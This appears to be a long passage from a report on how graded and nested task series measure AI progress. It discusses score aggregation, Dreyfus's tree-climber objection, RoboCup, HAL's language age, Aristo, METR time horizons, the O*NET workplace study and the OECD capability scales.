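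Restricting the topics raises a program's score only if the program fails because of its limited range. A program that succeeds in 1 percent of conversations on every topic scores 1 percent at every level. A program that fails because it can't produce ten acceptable replies in a row needs shorter conversations, and one that fails because the judges are strict needs partial credit. The conversation series in the first section grew in both topics and length for this reason, but a program that gets stuck on such a series could be stuck on either. Organisers can separate the two causes by testing every combination of topic range and conversation length, which makes 20 tests for five ranges and four lengths.

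### Average scores can rise as the task widens

Widening a task need not lower the score at all. Say that a program succeeds in 40 percent of conversations about opera and 80 percent of conversations about the weather. If the series begins with opera and then adds the weather with equal weight, the program's average goes up from 40 to 60 percent. If N is the score on the newly added part, the general rule is

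Sₖ₊₁ = (bₖSₖ + (bₖ₊₁ − bₖ)Nₖ₊₁) / bₖ₊₁

The average falls only if the system does worse on the new part than on the whole previous level. So a high score at a broad level doesn't imply a high score at the narrower levels inside it. In the example, an organiser looking for the widest level with a score of at least 50 percent would credit the program with both topics, although it fails most conversations about one of them.

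One repair is to score only the newly added part. For A and B, again with equal weights, the results would be as follows.

| Topics added | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 45% |
| 2 to 10 | 14% | 39% |
| 11 to 100 | 1% | 23% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 0% | 3% |

These figures can still rise from one row to the next, but a rise can no longer hide poor results on the new topics. They are also more sensitive when a step adds only a few topics. If a program scores 50 percent on 100 topics and fails completely on ten new ones, its average only drops to about 45 percent, while its score on the new topics is zero. The drawback is that the test no longer covers the whole level. A developer might improve a program on the new topics but make it worse on the old ones, so the organisers would still have to rerun the old ones.

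The other fix is to require a minimum score on every topic and report the program's score on its worst one. This score can't rise as the task widens, because the wider task still includes the earlier worst topic. For opera and the weather, it stays at 40 percent. It also reveals a weakness in medicine that excellent small talk would otherwise offset.

But measuring the minimum reliably takes many conversations. Suppose a program succeeds 80 percent of the time on each of 100 topics, and judges hold ten conversations on each. Even after those 1,000 conversations, there is a 96 percent chance that at least one topic shows a score of 50 percent or lower by chance. A single faulty topic can also bring the result down to zero. The floor effect would also reappear on the full task, since every system will have some subject it can't handle. Most people will too, so the required minimum would have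 to depend on how well people do on each topic.

Organisers could instead count the topics on which a program reaches some acceptable level, say success in half of all conversations. That count never falls as the task widens, and doing badly on one topic lowers it by only one point. Hernández-Orallo similarly suggests setting a tolerance for each task and asking whether performance is acceptable, because averages over different tasks may be meaningless unless their scores are comparable. However, the count loses detail near the threshold, since a program that succeeds in 49 percent of conversations on a topic gets no credit for that topic.

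### Who chooses and weights the tasks?

Legg and Hutter criticized the Turing Ratio for leaving open how to choose and weigh the tasks, which they count among the central problems in building any intelligence test. This criticism applies just as much to a nested series.

Their own solution is to include every environment that a computer could simulate. A system π acts in an environment μ, receives observations and rewards, and has an expected total reward V. Its universal intelligence is

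Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ, π)

where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simple environments therefore count for more. One whose description is ten bits longer than another's has about a thousandth of its weight.

The formula removes the need for a committee, but it doesn't suit human-complete tasks very well. No program can compute K in general, so a practical test needs a substitute. The weights also fall so fast that anything as complicated as a conversation with a person would hardly count. Legg and Hutter suggest measuring complexity relative to background knowledge such as Wikipedia, which would help, but then somebody has to choose it.

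A more modest reply is to publish the score on each part and let readers apply their own weights. On ten topics, A leads by 25 points on the first and B leads by an average of 25 points on the other nine. If readers weight those nine equally, A wins only if they give the first topic more than half the total weight. On 1,000 topics the ranking is less secure, because B's lead on most of the added topics is small. A would then win if readers gave the first topic more than about 16 percent of the weight and split the rest equally among the other 999, which isn't absurd if the first topic is the weather.

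The order of the topics also affects the scores. A does well at the first level because the series happens to begin with its speciality. If the series had begun with one of the next nine topics, A's first-level score would have been 14 percent on average. The starting topic matters less at the broad levels, which contain the same topics regardless of the order in which the organisers added them. Organisers can't avoid this choice by drawing the early topics at random from the full task, because that would bring back the near-zero scores.

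It is also unclear what the last level should contain. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) finds that existing tests don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and proposes a taxonomy of the abilities a general system should have. Some researchers doubt that matching people is the right goal, including those who co-wrote a *Science* article that CHIA summarised in August 2026. A nested series can't settle that disagreement, because it measures progress towards whatever last level its designers choose.

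### What people and machines find hard

Designers need the early levels to be easy for machines, but they usually have to guess which tasks those are based on what people find easy. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* suggests that machine intelligence may look uneven only because people use themselves as the standard.

The evidence shows only limited agreement between difficulty for people and difficulty for language models. *The Shared Word* (2026) compared people and models on Dutch word puzzles, with three human judgments for each puzzle. Aya Expanse 32B solved 47 percent of the puzzles where all three judgments were right and 18 percent of those where all three were wrong. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5 percent of the 43 puzzles where all three were wrong.

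Machines also fail at things that people find easy. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used puzzles about finding words that satisfy spelling rules. Models missed "data" and "papa" more than 92 percent of the time. About 83 percent of people found "loll", but the models missed it 98 percent of the time. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) reports that, of two types of misleading sentence, the one that is harder for people is easier for models.

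*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) compares how difficult deliberately obscured code is for models and for humans. For models that reason before answering, the rank correlation with human difficulty was about 0.24 to 0.30, where 1 would mean the same order of difficulty and 0 no relationship. For other models, it was not significantly different from zero.

Asking a model to rank the items by difficulty doesn't solve the problem. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), GPT-5's predictions of which questions students would find hard correlated only 0.34 with the real difficulties, compared with 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1. The models' predictions were closer to one another than to the students' results.

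Hernández-Orallo would define a task's difficulty without reference to people, as the logarithm of the number of computational steps needed to find an acceptable way of doing it, including the steps spent trying out and checking possible methods. His running example is a test in which the subject picks the panel with fewer dots. Researchers have given such tests to dolphins, sea lions and many other animals, and a programmer can write software that solves it perfectly, so an average score would depend on who took the test. His definition avoids that problem, but it can't yet rank conversation topics by difficulty, because nobody knows how many steps it takes to find an acceptable way of discussing, for example, gardening.

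Another option is to order the levels by how well earlier machines did on them, but that order may soon go out of date. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, looked for signs of difficulty in the internal activity of 60 language models. From this activity they could predict human difficulty ratings for one set of mathematics problems with a correlation of about 0.88, but they predicted ratings derived from models' performance much less accurately. As they trained one small model further, the human ratings became easier to predict and the machine-derived ratings harder. This is some reason to keep the human order as a starting point, although a model can represent how hard people find a problem and still fail the easy ones.

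If the topics are added in the wrong order, the sets are still nested and the scores on each part are still valid, but the organisers can no longer expect scores to fall smoothly from level to level. Some systems will fail an early level and pass a later addition, and the organisers will have to report that instead of a single position on the series.

### Preparing for the next level

Developers can see from a published series what to work on next. If the organisers announce nine new topics, a team can write nine new sets of stock replies, and its program will move up a level without any general improvement. Legg and Hutter thought that restricting the conversation in the Loebner contest had made the most successful entrants concentrate even more on faking human weaknesses.

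Broadening the task increases the work needed to prepare a separate program for each topic. At a week per topic, one person could cover ten topics in ten weeks, but 1,000 topics would take 19 years. Long before the number of topics reached 1,000, a method that handles many subjects at once would take less work. Broadening is a weaker deterrent to a company that can hire 1,000 people for a week.

Keeping the chosen topics secret also helps. If judges draw 100 topics at random from a list of 1,000, a program prepared for 100 topics on the list will be ready for only about ten of those drawn. Hernández-Orallo likewise recommends random selection from a large pool, because a system can memorise a short fixed list.

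Preparation doesn't make a score false, though. A program that can discuss 1,000 topics because its developers worked on each of them can still discuss those topics, but its score is weaker evidence that it can discuss others. Organisers can test this directly by adding some topics from beyond the current level to every test and reporting the results on them separately. A large drop on those topics would suggest that the program has moved up the levels through preparation.

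### Dreyfus's climber

A system could move steadily up a series by a method that will never reach the end. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made this objection in a RAND Corporation report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965). Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who had edited an anthology of AI research, claimed that the field was making tangible progress and defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim tangible progress towards flight to the moon. In a footnote, he gave the example of a restricted subset, a program that answered questions about baseball in a very limited vocabulary. The anthology had presented this program as an important first step towards explaining comprehension.

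A better-known version, which Franz attributes to a 1992 work by Dreyfus, adds that the climber "can report steady progress, all the way to the top of the tree". The roboticist Rodney Brooks's version places human-level intelligence on the moon and compares current AI to an early aeroplane. Engineers can improve aeroplanes for a century but will still need to invent rockets to get there.

A nested series of tasks can still make progress look greater than it is. Heights are nested too, since every climb to 30 metres includes a climb to 10, and a series of heights can end at the moon. Suppose the levels are 1 metre, 10 metres, 100 metres and so on up to 100,000 kilometres, with the moon as the tenth and last. A man who climbs a 30-metre tree has passed two of the ten levels. Someone could report that he is a fifth of the way there, when he has covered less than a ten-millionth of the distance.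 The conversation series with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 topics could lead to the same mistake, so organisers should report the breadth of a level as well as its number.

Even accurate distances wouldn't show whether the method has a limit. Dreyfus recognised that slowing progress could have two causes. A task may get steadily harder, as acceleration does near the speed of light, or it may contain a break that no amount of incremental progress will cross. In his preface to Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Anthony Oettinger noted that what Dreyfus took for a barrier might be the normal difficulty of solving hard problems, and that new evidence might one day show which it was.

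The evidence since then is mixed. In 1965 Dreyfus complained that nine years of work on chess had taken programs only from playing badly on a six-by-six board to playing badly on a full one. He thought digital computers could play chess only to a small extent. But chess programs kept improving, largely by searching further and faster, and one beat the world champion in 1997, so in chess incremental progress did lead to human-level play.

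The keyword methods behind ELIZA and PC Therapist were limited in how well they could converse, and Dreyfus's comparison suits them well. Researchers got past that limit by training large neural networks on text. But Dreyfus had also classed the use of natural language as entirely out of reach of digital computers and expected that it would take a new kind of machine. He was right that the field needed a different approach, but language models run on digital computers.

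Franz proposes a way round the objection. Researchers should build a program that solves all simple problems of every kind, and only then raise the limit on complexity. Progress is the highest limit up to which the program still solves everything. His test problem is data compression. For each string x that a short program can generate, the score compares the program p that the system finds with the best program p*:

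r = (|x| − |p|) / (|x| − |p*|)

The vertical bars stand for length, and p* is the best program when running time counts against it as well as length. A score of 1 means the system has compressed the string as well as possible. The levels are nested because programs of up to 20 bits can generate every string that programs of up to 10 bits can. Franz argues that since the program is general from the beginning, nobody can object that it may fail to generalise.

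But a general method can have a ceiling too. A program that tries every possible shorter program would get full marks at the lowest levels. There are about a million programs of 20 bits and about a trillion of 40, so it would soon run out of time at higher levels. Franz accepts that such a search is intractable and wants a general compressor that works quite differently. His measure would reveal the search program's ceiling only once the program reached it, just as a series of topics revealed A's.

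Stuart Russell, in *Defining Intelligence*, would start with very restricted machines and environments, for which researchers can work out the best possible program. This gives a firm standard for the narrow case but leaves open what happens in broader ones.

The resources each step takes give some warning of a dead end before the scores do. Wang distinguishes skill, which is how well a system performs at a given moment, from intelligence, which shows in how fast its performance improves with experience. Organisers could apply this to a nested series by recording how much work, data or computing each new topic took. If the thousandth topic takes a program's developers as long as the tenth, they are adding topics one at a time and can estimate when they will run out of money. If the resources needed per topic keep falling, the method is carrying something over from one subject to the next.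 The fall could still stop at any level, so even this record can't rule out that the method will stall on a broader task.

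## How well have graded series worked in practice?

The two conversation programs in the last section are imaginary, but people have built real series that run from easy tasks to hard ones. Four questions show how close a series comes to a nested one:

1. Does each level contain the one before it?
2. Do the levels get broader?
3. Do the scores separate better systems from worse ones?
4. Is the last level the real goal?

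The robot soccer competition RoboCup comes closest to a graded series for a human-complete task, although soccer itself is not human-complete. METR's time horizon has been the most useful series for comparing AI models, but it grades tasks by length, not breadth.

### Robot soccer

In 1997, a group of researchers set the goal of having a team of humanoid robots beat the human world champions at soccer by 2050. RoboCup works towards this goal through regular competitions. Each year an elected committee debates how to change the rules so that the game gets harder without getting out of reach. The first tabletop games were played on a ping-pong table so that nobody had to build a special pitch, and people without robots could enter a simulation. In the mid-2000s, the organisers stopped putting special lighting over the pitches. According to RoboCup's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made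 History in Incheon* (2026), the first humanoid contest, in Fukuoka in 2002, had very limited challenges instead of a full game.

Rule changes of this kind produce nearly nested levels. A robot that can play in ordinary light can usually also play under special lights, so removing the special lights adds new situations and keeps the old ones. The size divisions work differently. AIhub's *#RoboCup2026* (2026) lists separate winners for small, middle and large humanoids, and a team can't move up a division just by playing better.

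On 5 July 2026, in Incheon, South Korea, two humanoid teams played eleven against eleven for the first time. B-Human, from Bremen, beat HTWK Robots, from Leipzig, 4-0. They had finished first and second in the middle division. RoboCup called it a full match, but the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI, 2026), which runs B-Human jointly with the University of Bremen, reported that it lasted one half and took place after the official competition, on a much larger field than usual.

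The robots are still a long way from a World Cup final. At a tournament in Beijing in August, they played on fields measuring 22 by 14 metres, which DFKI's *Double Victory in Beijing* (2026) describes as significantly larger than those at earlier RoboCup tournaments. A World Cup pitch is normally 105 by 68 metres, about 23 times the area. In one of the two Beijing competitions, matches had two ten-minute halves, less than a quarter of the length of a human match.

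RoboCup always produces a ranking, even if every robot is terrible, because one team scores more goals than the other. Like the Loebner Prize's bronze medal, it compares entrants only with each other, so a 4–0 score doesn't measure how either team would do against people. It also doesn't prove that the winner is the better team, since two equally good teams that score four goals between them will split them 4–0 one time in eight.

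Unlike the Loebner organisers, RoboCup can show progress by the conditions under which its robots play. No team in 2002 could manage a match with eleven humanoids a side on a large field, so playing one today is real progress, whoever wins. It is a rough measure, because the committee decides when to make the game harder. Ubbo Visser, RoboCup's president, credited the gains to new robot bodies as well as better AI. Both teams in the Incheon match used robots made by Booster Robotics, so the result mostly reflects their software, while the improvement over earlier years reflects both hardware and software.

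The last level of RoboCup, beating the world champions at soccer, matches the project's goal exactly, which is rare. RoboCup is 29 years into a 53-year project, but nobody knows how much of the work is done. A robot team that beat the champions might also be unable to do anything except play soccer.

### A child's language age

In 1950, Turing suggested that researchers might build a machine like a child's mind and educate it, instead of programming an adult mind directly. In August 2001, The Tribune (2001) reported that Artificial Intelligence NV, the Israeli company behind the HAL project, aimed to develop HAL into an adult program that could pass the Turing Test within ten years.

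Treister-Goren and Hutchens, in *Creating AI*, describe HAL, a program that learned using two statistical models. One predicted the next character of a conversation, and the other predicted which output would please its trainer. The trainer could accept the beginning of a reply, delete the rest and type a better ending. The accepted part counted as a reward, and the point where the deletion began counted as a punishment. HAL started with single characters, joined characters that often occurred together into longer chunks, and could learn half a dozen words from one page of dialogue.

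The company measured HAL's language age by comparing the program's conversation with what children typically say at each stage. At the first milestone, a psycholinguist read an unedited transcript and concluded that HAL conversed like a 15-month-old. It used ten words, nearly all nouns, and responded sensibly to about 60. Its utterances averaged about one and a half words. An ordinary Turing Test would have given such a program zero, so the language age solved the problem of measuring progress when scores are at the floor.

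The company announced that HAL had passed the Turing Test at the level of a 15-month-old. That overstates the result, because only one expert read one program's transcript, and she did not have to distinguish it from a real child's. Treister-Goren and Hutchens call her unsuspecting, but they also write that she knew HAL was a computer program. When HAL typed "block" instead of "book", she attributed the mistake to the two words sounding alike to a small child. HAL only exchanged typed characters with its trainer, so it could not have confused the words by their sound.

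The evidence for the second milestone, at 18 months, was weaker. It was an extract from one of the company's own transcripts, in which the trainer had corrected some of HAL's replies. Just after the trainer mentioned bananas, HAL did say that monkeys eat bananas, a phrase it had kept from an earlier conversation about the zoo.

No adult program had followed by 2011. Later projects that tried to teach machines in childlike stages also struggled to reach the fluent speech of a toddler. The programs that eventually learned to converse were language models, which learned from enormous amounts of mostly adult text and never went through a stage like a child's second year. GPT-2 wrote long sentences with an adult's vocabulary but lost track of what it was writing about, so it would have rated as an adult on sentence length and as a small child on staying on topic.

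Treister-Goren and Hutchens had noticed this problem in the programs of their time. They remark that a program may produce sentences as complex as a five-year-old's but use pronouns no better than a nine-month-old. In children, these skills develop roughly together, so an average age is a fair summary. When a program's skills are at very different levels, an average age doesn't describe it accurately, and a profile of the separate measures is more informative.

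Other researchers kept the idea of ordering tests by human development. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), Adams, Arel and colleagues used two psychological theories of child development to arrange seven test scenarios as milestones between birth and adulthood, but they did not set out a route from one milestone to the next. They also quoted a warning, which applies to any graded series, that a design that meets some of the requirements for general intelligence may not be extendable to the rest.

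### Science exams by school grade

School exams offer a ready-made series because teachers have sorted the questions by age. After Aristo, the Allen Institute's science program, averaged 75 percent on fourth-grade questions, the eighth-grade exam was the obvious next target.

In 2019, the institute reported that a new version of Aristo, built on language models such as BERT and RoBERTa, scored more than 90 percent on New York's eighth-grade science exam and more than 83 percent on the twelfth-grade exam. Like the earlier scores, these covered only multiple-choice questions without diagrams.

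Aristo did better on the eighth-grade exam than on the twelfth-grade one, so the grades were in the right order. But the four years of school between the exams were a poor guide to how much harder the second was for the program. Once Aristo could do the eighth-grade exam, it could do most of the twelfth-grade one. Anyone who had used the rate of progress from fourth to eighth grade to predict when a program would manage twelfth would have given a date years too late.

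School exams are graded but not nested, because an eighth-grade exam doesn't repeat the fourth-grade questions. An organiser could easily fix this by setting both exams. The top of the series would be harder to fix, because a pupil who finishes twelfth grade has also drawn diagrams, written explanations and done experiments, all of which Aristo's tests left out.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

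METR's series grades tasks by how long they take people. An AI model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50 percent. Because length is measured in human working time, a model might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes, or fail it after a day.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. They combined two existing collections of tasks, RE-Bench and HCAST, with 66 new and shorter ones. The collection has since grown to 228 tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain how METR turns them into a horizon:

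1. Software engineers attempt each task against the clock, usually about four times in total. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary mean. For 29 percent of the tasks there were too few valid successes, so an expert's value stands in.
2. Each AI model attempts the same tasks several times with no human help, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
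3. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates success to task length.

The curve is logistic, like the item response curves in the second section, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. A higher α means a stronger model, and β sets how much the odds of success fall each time the length doubles. At a success rate of 50 percent the left side is zero, and at 80 percent it is ln 4, or about 1.39. Solving for t gives the two horizons:

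t₅₀ = 2^(α/β)

t₈₀ = 2^((α − 1.39)/β)

Suppose that a model has α = 4.14 and β = 0.6. The curve then gives these chances of success:

| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 14% |

This model has a 50 percent horizon of two hours and an 80 percent horizon of 24 minutes. The second figure is more useful to someone who needs reliable work. The model sometimes fails tasks far shorter than its horizon and completes a few that are much longer.

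The method deals well with the floor effect. Because the series includes tasks short enough for weak models to complete and long enough for strong models to fail, every result helps to fit the curve. Two models can have very different horizons even if both score zero on eight-hour tasks.

### From four minutes to the ceiling

Kwa and colleagues found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up in 2024. They estimated a horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. They attributed the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at recovering from mistakes, reasoning logically and using tools.

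In January 2026, METR released a larger set of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also removed or repaired tasks that were confusing or had faulty scoring, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. On the new set, the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. METR's estimates for some of the leading models show how far the series has come:

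| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

A correction in March 2026 lowered METR's January values for recent models by up to 20 percent, so the figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are slightly too high. Between the table's first and last rows, the horizon grew at least 240-fold in about three years. None of the pass-or-fail tests in this report has measured progress over such a wide range.

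The series then ran short of hard tasks. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) called the expanded set "nearly saturated" a month after the set's release. In May, METR added Mythos Preview to its running record, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, but gave only a lower limit for the model's time horizon and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person that long, so a model that succeeds on three of them could have a true success rate on such tasks of anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent.

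The METR plot that Nguyen and Fithian reproduce ends with Mythos Preview. Analysts who extend the trend now have to leave out the strongest models. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which projects when horizons will reach a working week or a working year, follows METR's rule of excluding any model with a horizon above 16 hours.

METR could add longer tasks, but calibrating them takes many hours of skilled work. Four attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours, so fifty such tasks would take 8,000 hours, or about four years of one person's time. At recent rates of progress, the best models' horizon would double several times in those four years.

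### Length is not breadth

METR's levels are not nested, because a longer task doesn't usually contain the shorter ones. Training a classifier for ten hours involves some of the same work as repairing a function for ten minutes, but the repair is not part of the training. Like a nested series, though, METR's set can show whether a new model has got worse at short tasks, because METR keeps those tasks in the set.

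The tasks also don't get broader as they get longer. They come from software engineering and neighbouring fields such as machine learning and cybersecurity. Toby Ord notes in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that a program could score every task in the original set, and that AI training by trial and error works best on such tasks. He also points out that the time a task takes a person can be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. AI models fail some simple puzzles about spatial relations or physical objects that people solve in seconds, but machines can quickly do some work that would take a person an extremely long time.

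A horizon thus depends on both the model and the collection of tasks. Estimates based on WeirdML, another benchmark, showed a similar doubling time of about five months, but the horizons were almost four times as long as METR's. On video understanding, METR found that how long a task took humans hardly predicted whether models succeeded. The series also has no last level. A model with a horizon of a year could do very long software projects, but we still wouldn't know whether it could teach a class or settle a quarrel between colleagues.

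Even within software, equal steps on METR's scale do not add equal difficulty. In METR's formula, each doubling in length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks, but estimated the shape of the relationship from the data. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, and rises fairly steadily outside that range.

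In Nguyen and Fithian's analysis, going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The estimates change most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new ones fall outside METR's own margin of error. On tasks held back from the fitting, the new curves predicted success better than the straight-line version on all twelve measures that Nguyen and Fithian tried. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

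Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to the horizons on METR's original plot. The plot therefore seems to rank and space the models quite well, though its labels in human time are doubtful. They add that we can't assume difficulty will rise steadily with length for tasks longer than the present ones, which run up to about 30 hours. Difficulty might level off again or climb steeply.

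### Sixty thousand judgments by workers

In a much broader study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) found a different relationship between task length and success. They took their tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do at work. They used GPT-4 to pick tasks on which a language model might save at least a tenth of the time, and wrote specific examples of them. Five out of 41 language models answered each example. People with experience of the job rated every answer from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept it without changes.

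The July 2026 version covers more than 6,000 tasks and 60,000 ratings. Across all the models, 60 percent of the answers were acceptable, 50 percent were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27 percent were better.

Mertens and colleagues found that task length made surprisingly little difference. On their curve, a tenfold increase in the time a task takes a person lowers the success rate by only about 7 points, for example from 60 percent to 53 percent. When they fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data, it was four times as steep, and the same increase lowers success from 60 percent to about 34 percent.

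The wave and the tide in the title are two ways AI might improve at work tasks. In a wave, the curve is steep, and each new model goes from almost always failing to almost always succeeding at tasks of a certain length. In a tide, the curve is flat, and success rises slowly on tasks of every length. Mertens and colleagues found a tide. Between mid-2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks of an hour and a half rose from about 60 percent to just over 70 percent, and it rose at about the same pace on shorter and longer tasks.

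Their first version, from April, used a little over 17,000 ratings and reported a larger improvement, from about 50 to 65 percent on tasks of three to four hours. The slope and success rates in the July version imply roughly 58 and 68 percent for tasks of that length. The larger sample raised the starting point and reduced the gain from about 15 points to 10.

Time horizons mean almost nothing when success rates barely fall as tasks get longer. If a model improves from 60 to 70 percent on tasks of a given length, the task length it can handle at a fixed success rate grows about 2.6-fold with METR's slope, but about 43-fold with the flatter slope that Mertens and colleagues found. They calculate a doubling time of 2.7 months, but warn that a nearly flat curve can produce a very short doubling time even if the models have hardly improved. They prefer to report the change in success rates.

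### Why the two curves differ

Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference in slope. METR's set includes tasks that take only seconds, which might make its curve steeper, but removing the shortest ones barely changed it. The workers' guesses about how long a task takes are surely imprecise, which would flatten the curve, but the typical guess would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole difference. Mixing many models together doesn't explain it either, because the curves of individual models were mostly flat too.

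They suspect the main reason is the tasks themselves. METR's tasks have a definite right answer, and a single mistake can ruin hours of work, whereas an answer to an office task can be a little worse and still acceptable. Subject matter explains less than one might expect, because computing and mathematics jobs also had a fairly flat curve in their data.

Another reason may be that the long tasks in the study omitted some of the work that makes them long. Each description had to include all the necessary information, and the models answered in at most 700 words of text. Much of the work that takes a person ten hours, such as finding documents, opening files and asking colleagues, was already done or unnecessary. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge this omission.

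The Remote Labor Index suggests that the kind of work required matters a great deal. Its median project takes 11.5 hours, and in October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects to a standard a client would accept. For tasks of that length at about that time, the curve that Mertens and colleagues fitted gives a success rate of around 65 percent. People judged the work in both studies, but agents in the Remote Labor Index had to deliver finished drawings, animations or recordings as good as a professional's, while the models in the other study had to write a page or so about a task.

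Nguyen and Fithian instead take the flat curve to show that, across a broad range of work, how long a task takes humans is a poor predictor of whether AI will succeed at it. If they are right, the curve is weak evidence about whether progress is sudden or gradual.

Suppose that every year a model learns to do ten more out of a hundred one-hour tasks and ten more out of a hundred ten-hour tasks, going straight from always failing to always succeeding on each. Its success rate rises by ten percentage points a year at both lengths, so progress looks gradual. But a worker whose main task is one of those the model learns that year goes from safe to replaceable within the year.

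METR's data suggest that success on a single task is often close to all or nothing. In 83 percent of cases where a model attempted a task, its attempts either all succeeded or all failed. If each attempt had been an independent draw from METR's curve, that would have happened in only about 60 percent of cases. Office tasks may behave differently, but the averages in the study don't show whether they do. The claim that workers will see change coming is therefore less well supported than the finding that success rises at every task length.

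The O\*NET tasks have the breadth that METR's lack, with 22 job families ranging from management to farming. But they aren't graded by difficulty. In half of those families, including law and health care, success rates had no clear relationship with how long the tasks take humans, so sorting the tasks by human time doesn't order them from easy to hard. The best models also already had success rates above 50 percent when the study began. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88 to 97 percent by 2030 if progress continues at the same pace, so this test is also approaching saturation.

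### Levels assigned by experts

A graded series also need not be based on a single set of tasks. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments on economic policy, has described five levels for each of nine human abilities: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking about one's own and others' reasoning, knowledge and memory, vision, handling objects, and robotic intelligence. More than 50 experts worked on the scales over five years, and the OECD released a trial version on 3 June 2025. Its later technical volume includes a draft scale for consciousness, which the trial version left out.

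Each level has a short description of what AI systems at that level can do accurately and consistently. According to CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills*, level 1 consists of tasks that most people in the field regard as solved, and level 5 means performing as well as humans in real situations. To rate current AI, the experts look at formal tests and benchmark results, add their own judgment where the tests are limited, and choose the description that fits best. They rate the state of the art in each ability, so the scales are not meant to compare different companies' models.

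One advantage of using judgment is that experts can ignore a benchmark they know is faulty, or a score that depends more on the harness than on the model, as with ARC-AGI-3. They can also rate abilities such as social interaction, for which there is no good test to average. The scales have no floor effect, because every ability starts at level 1 or above, and they come closer to the breadth of a human-complete task than anything else in this section. In the results the OECD published with its methods, AI was most advanced in language, vision and data analysis, and least advanced in social intelligence, creativity and acting independently in the physical world.

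The drawback of using five levels is imprecision. AI can only move up four times between the easiest tasks and human performance, and the scales don't show any progress between those moves. METR's time-horizon estimate for the best models rose from about two hours to at least 16 within roughly a year of the scales' release, and an ability could stay at the same level throughout such a change. When a rating does go up, readers can't tell how much of the change comes from better systems and how much from experts changing their minds, unless the same experts also re-rate the older systems.

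Mistakes in the levels carry over to any analysis that uses them. OECD (2026) uses the scales to estimate how exposed occupations are to AI. If the experts rate AI one level too high on social interaction, every job that depends on that skill will look more exposed than it is.

The levels are supposed to be cumulative, so a system at level 4 should be able to do what level 3 describes. Machines' abilities often don't follow that order, as the spelling puzzles in the last section showed. An expert may have to rate a system that does some things at level 4 very well but fails at something in level 2. A rating of level 1 leaves out much of what the system can do, while a rating of level 4 implies that it can do things it can't. The experts can compromise on level 3, but that rating has both problems.
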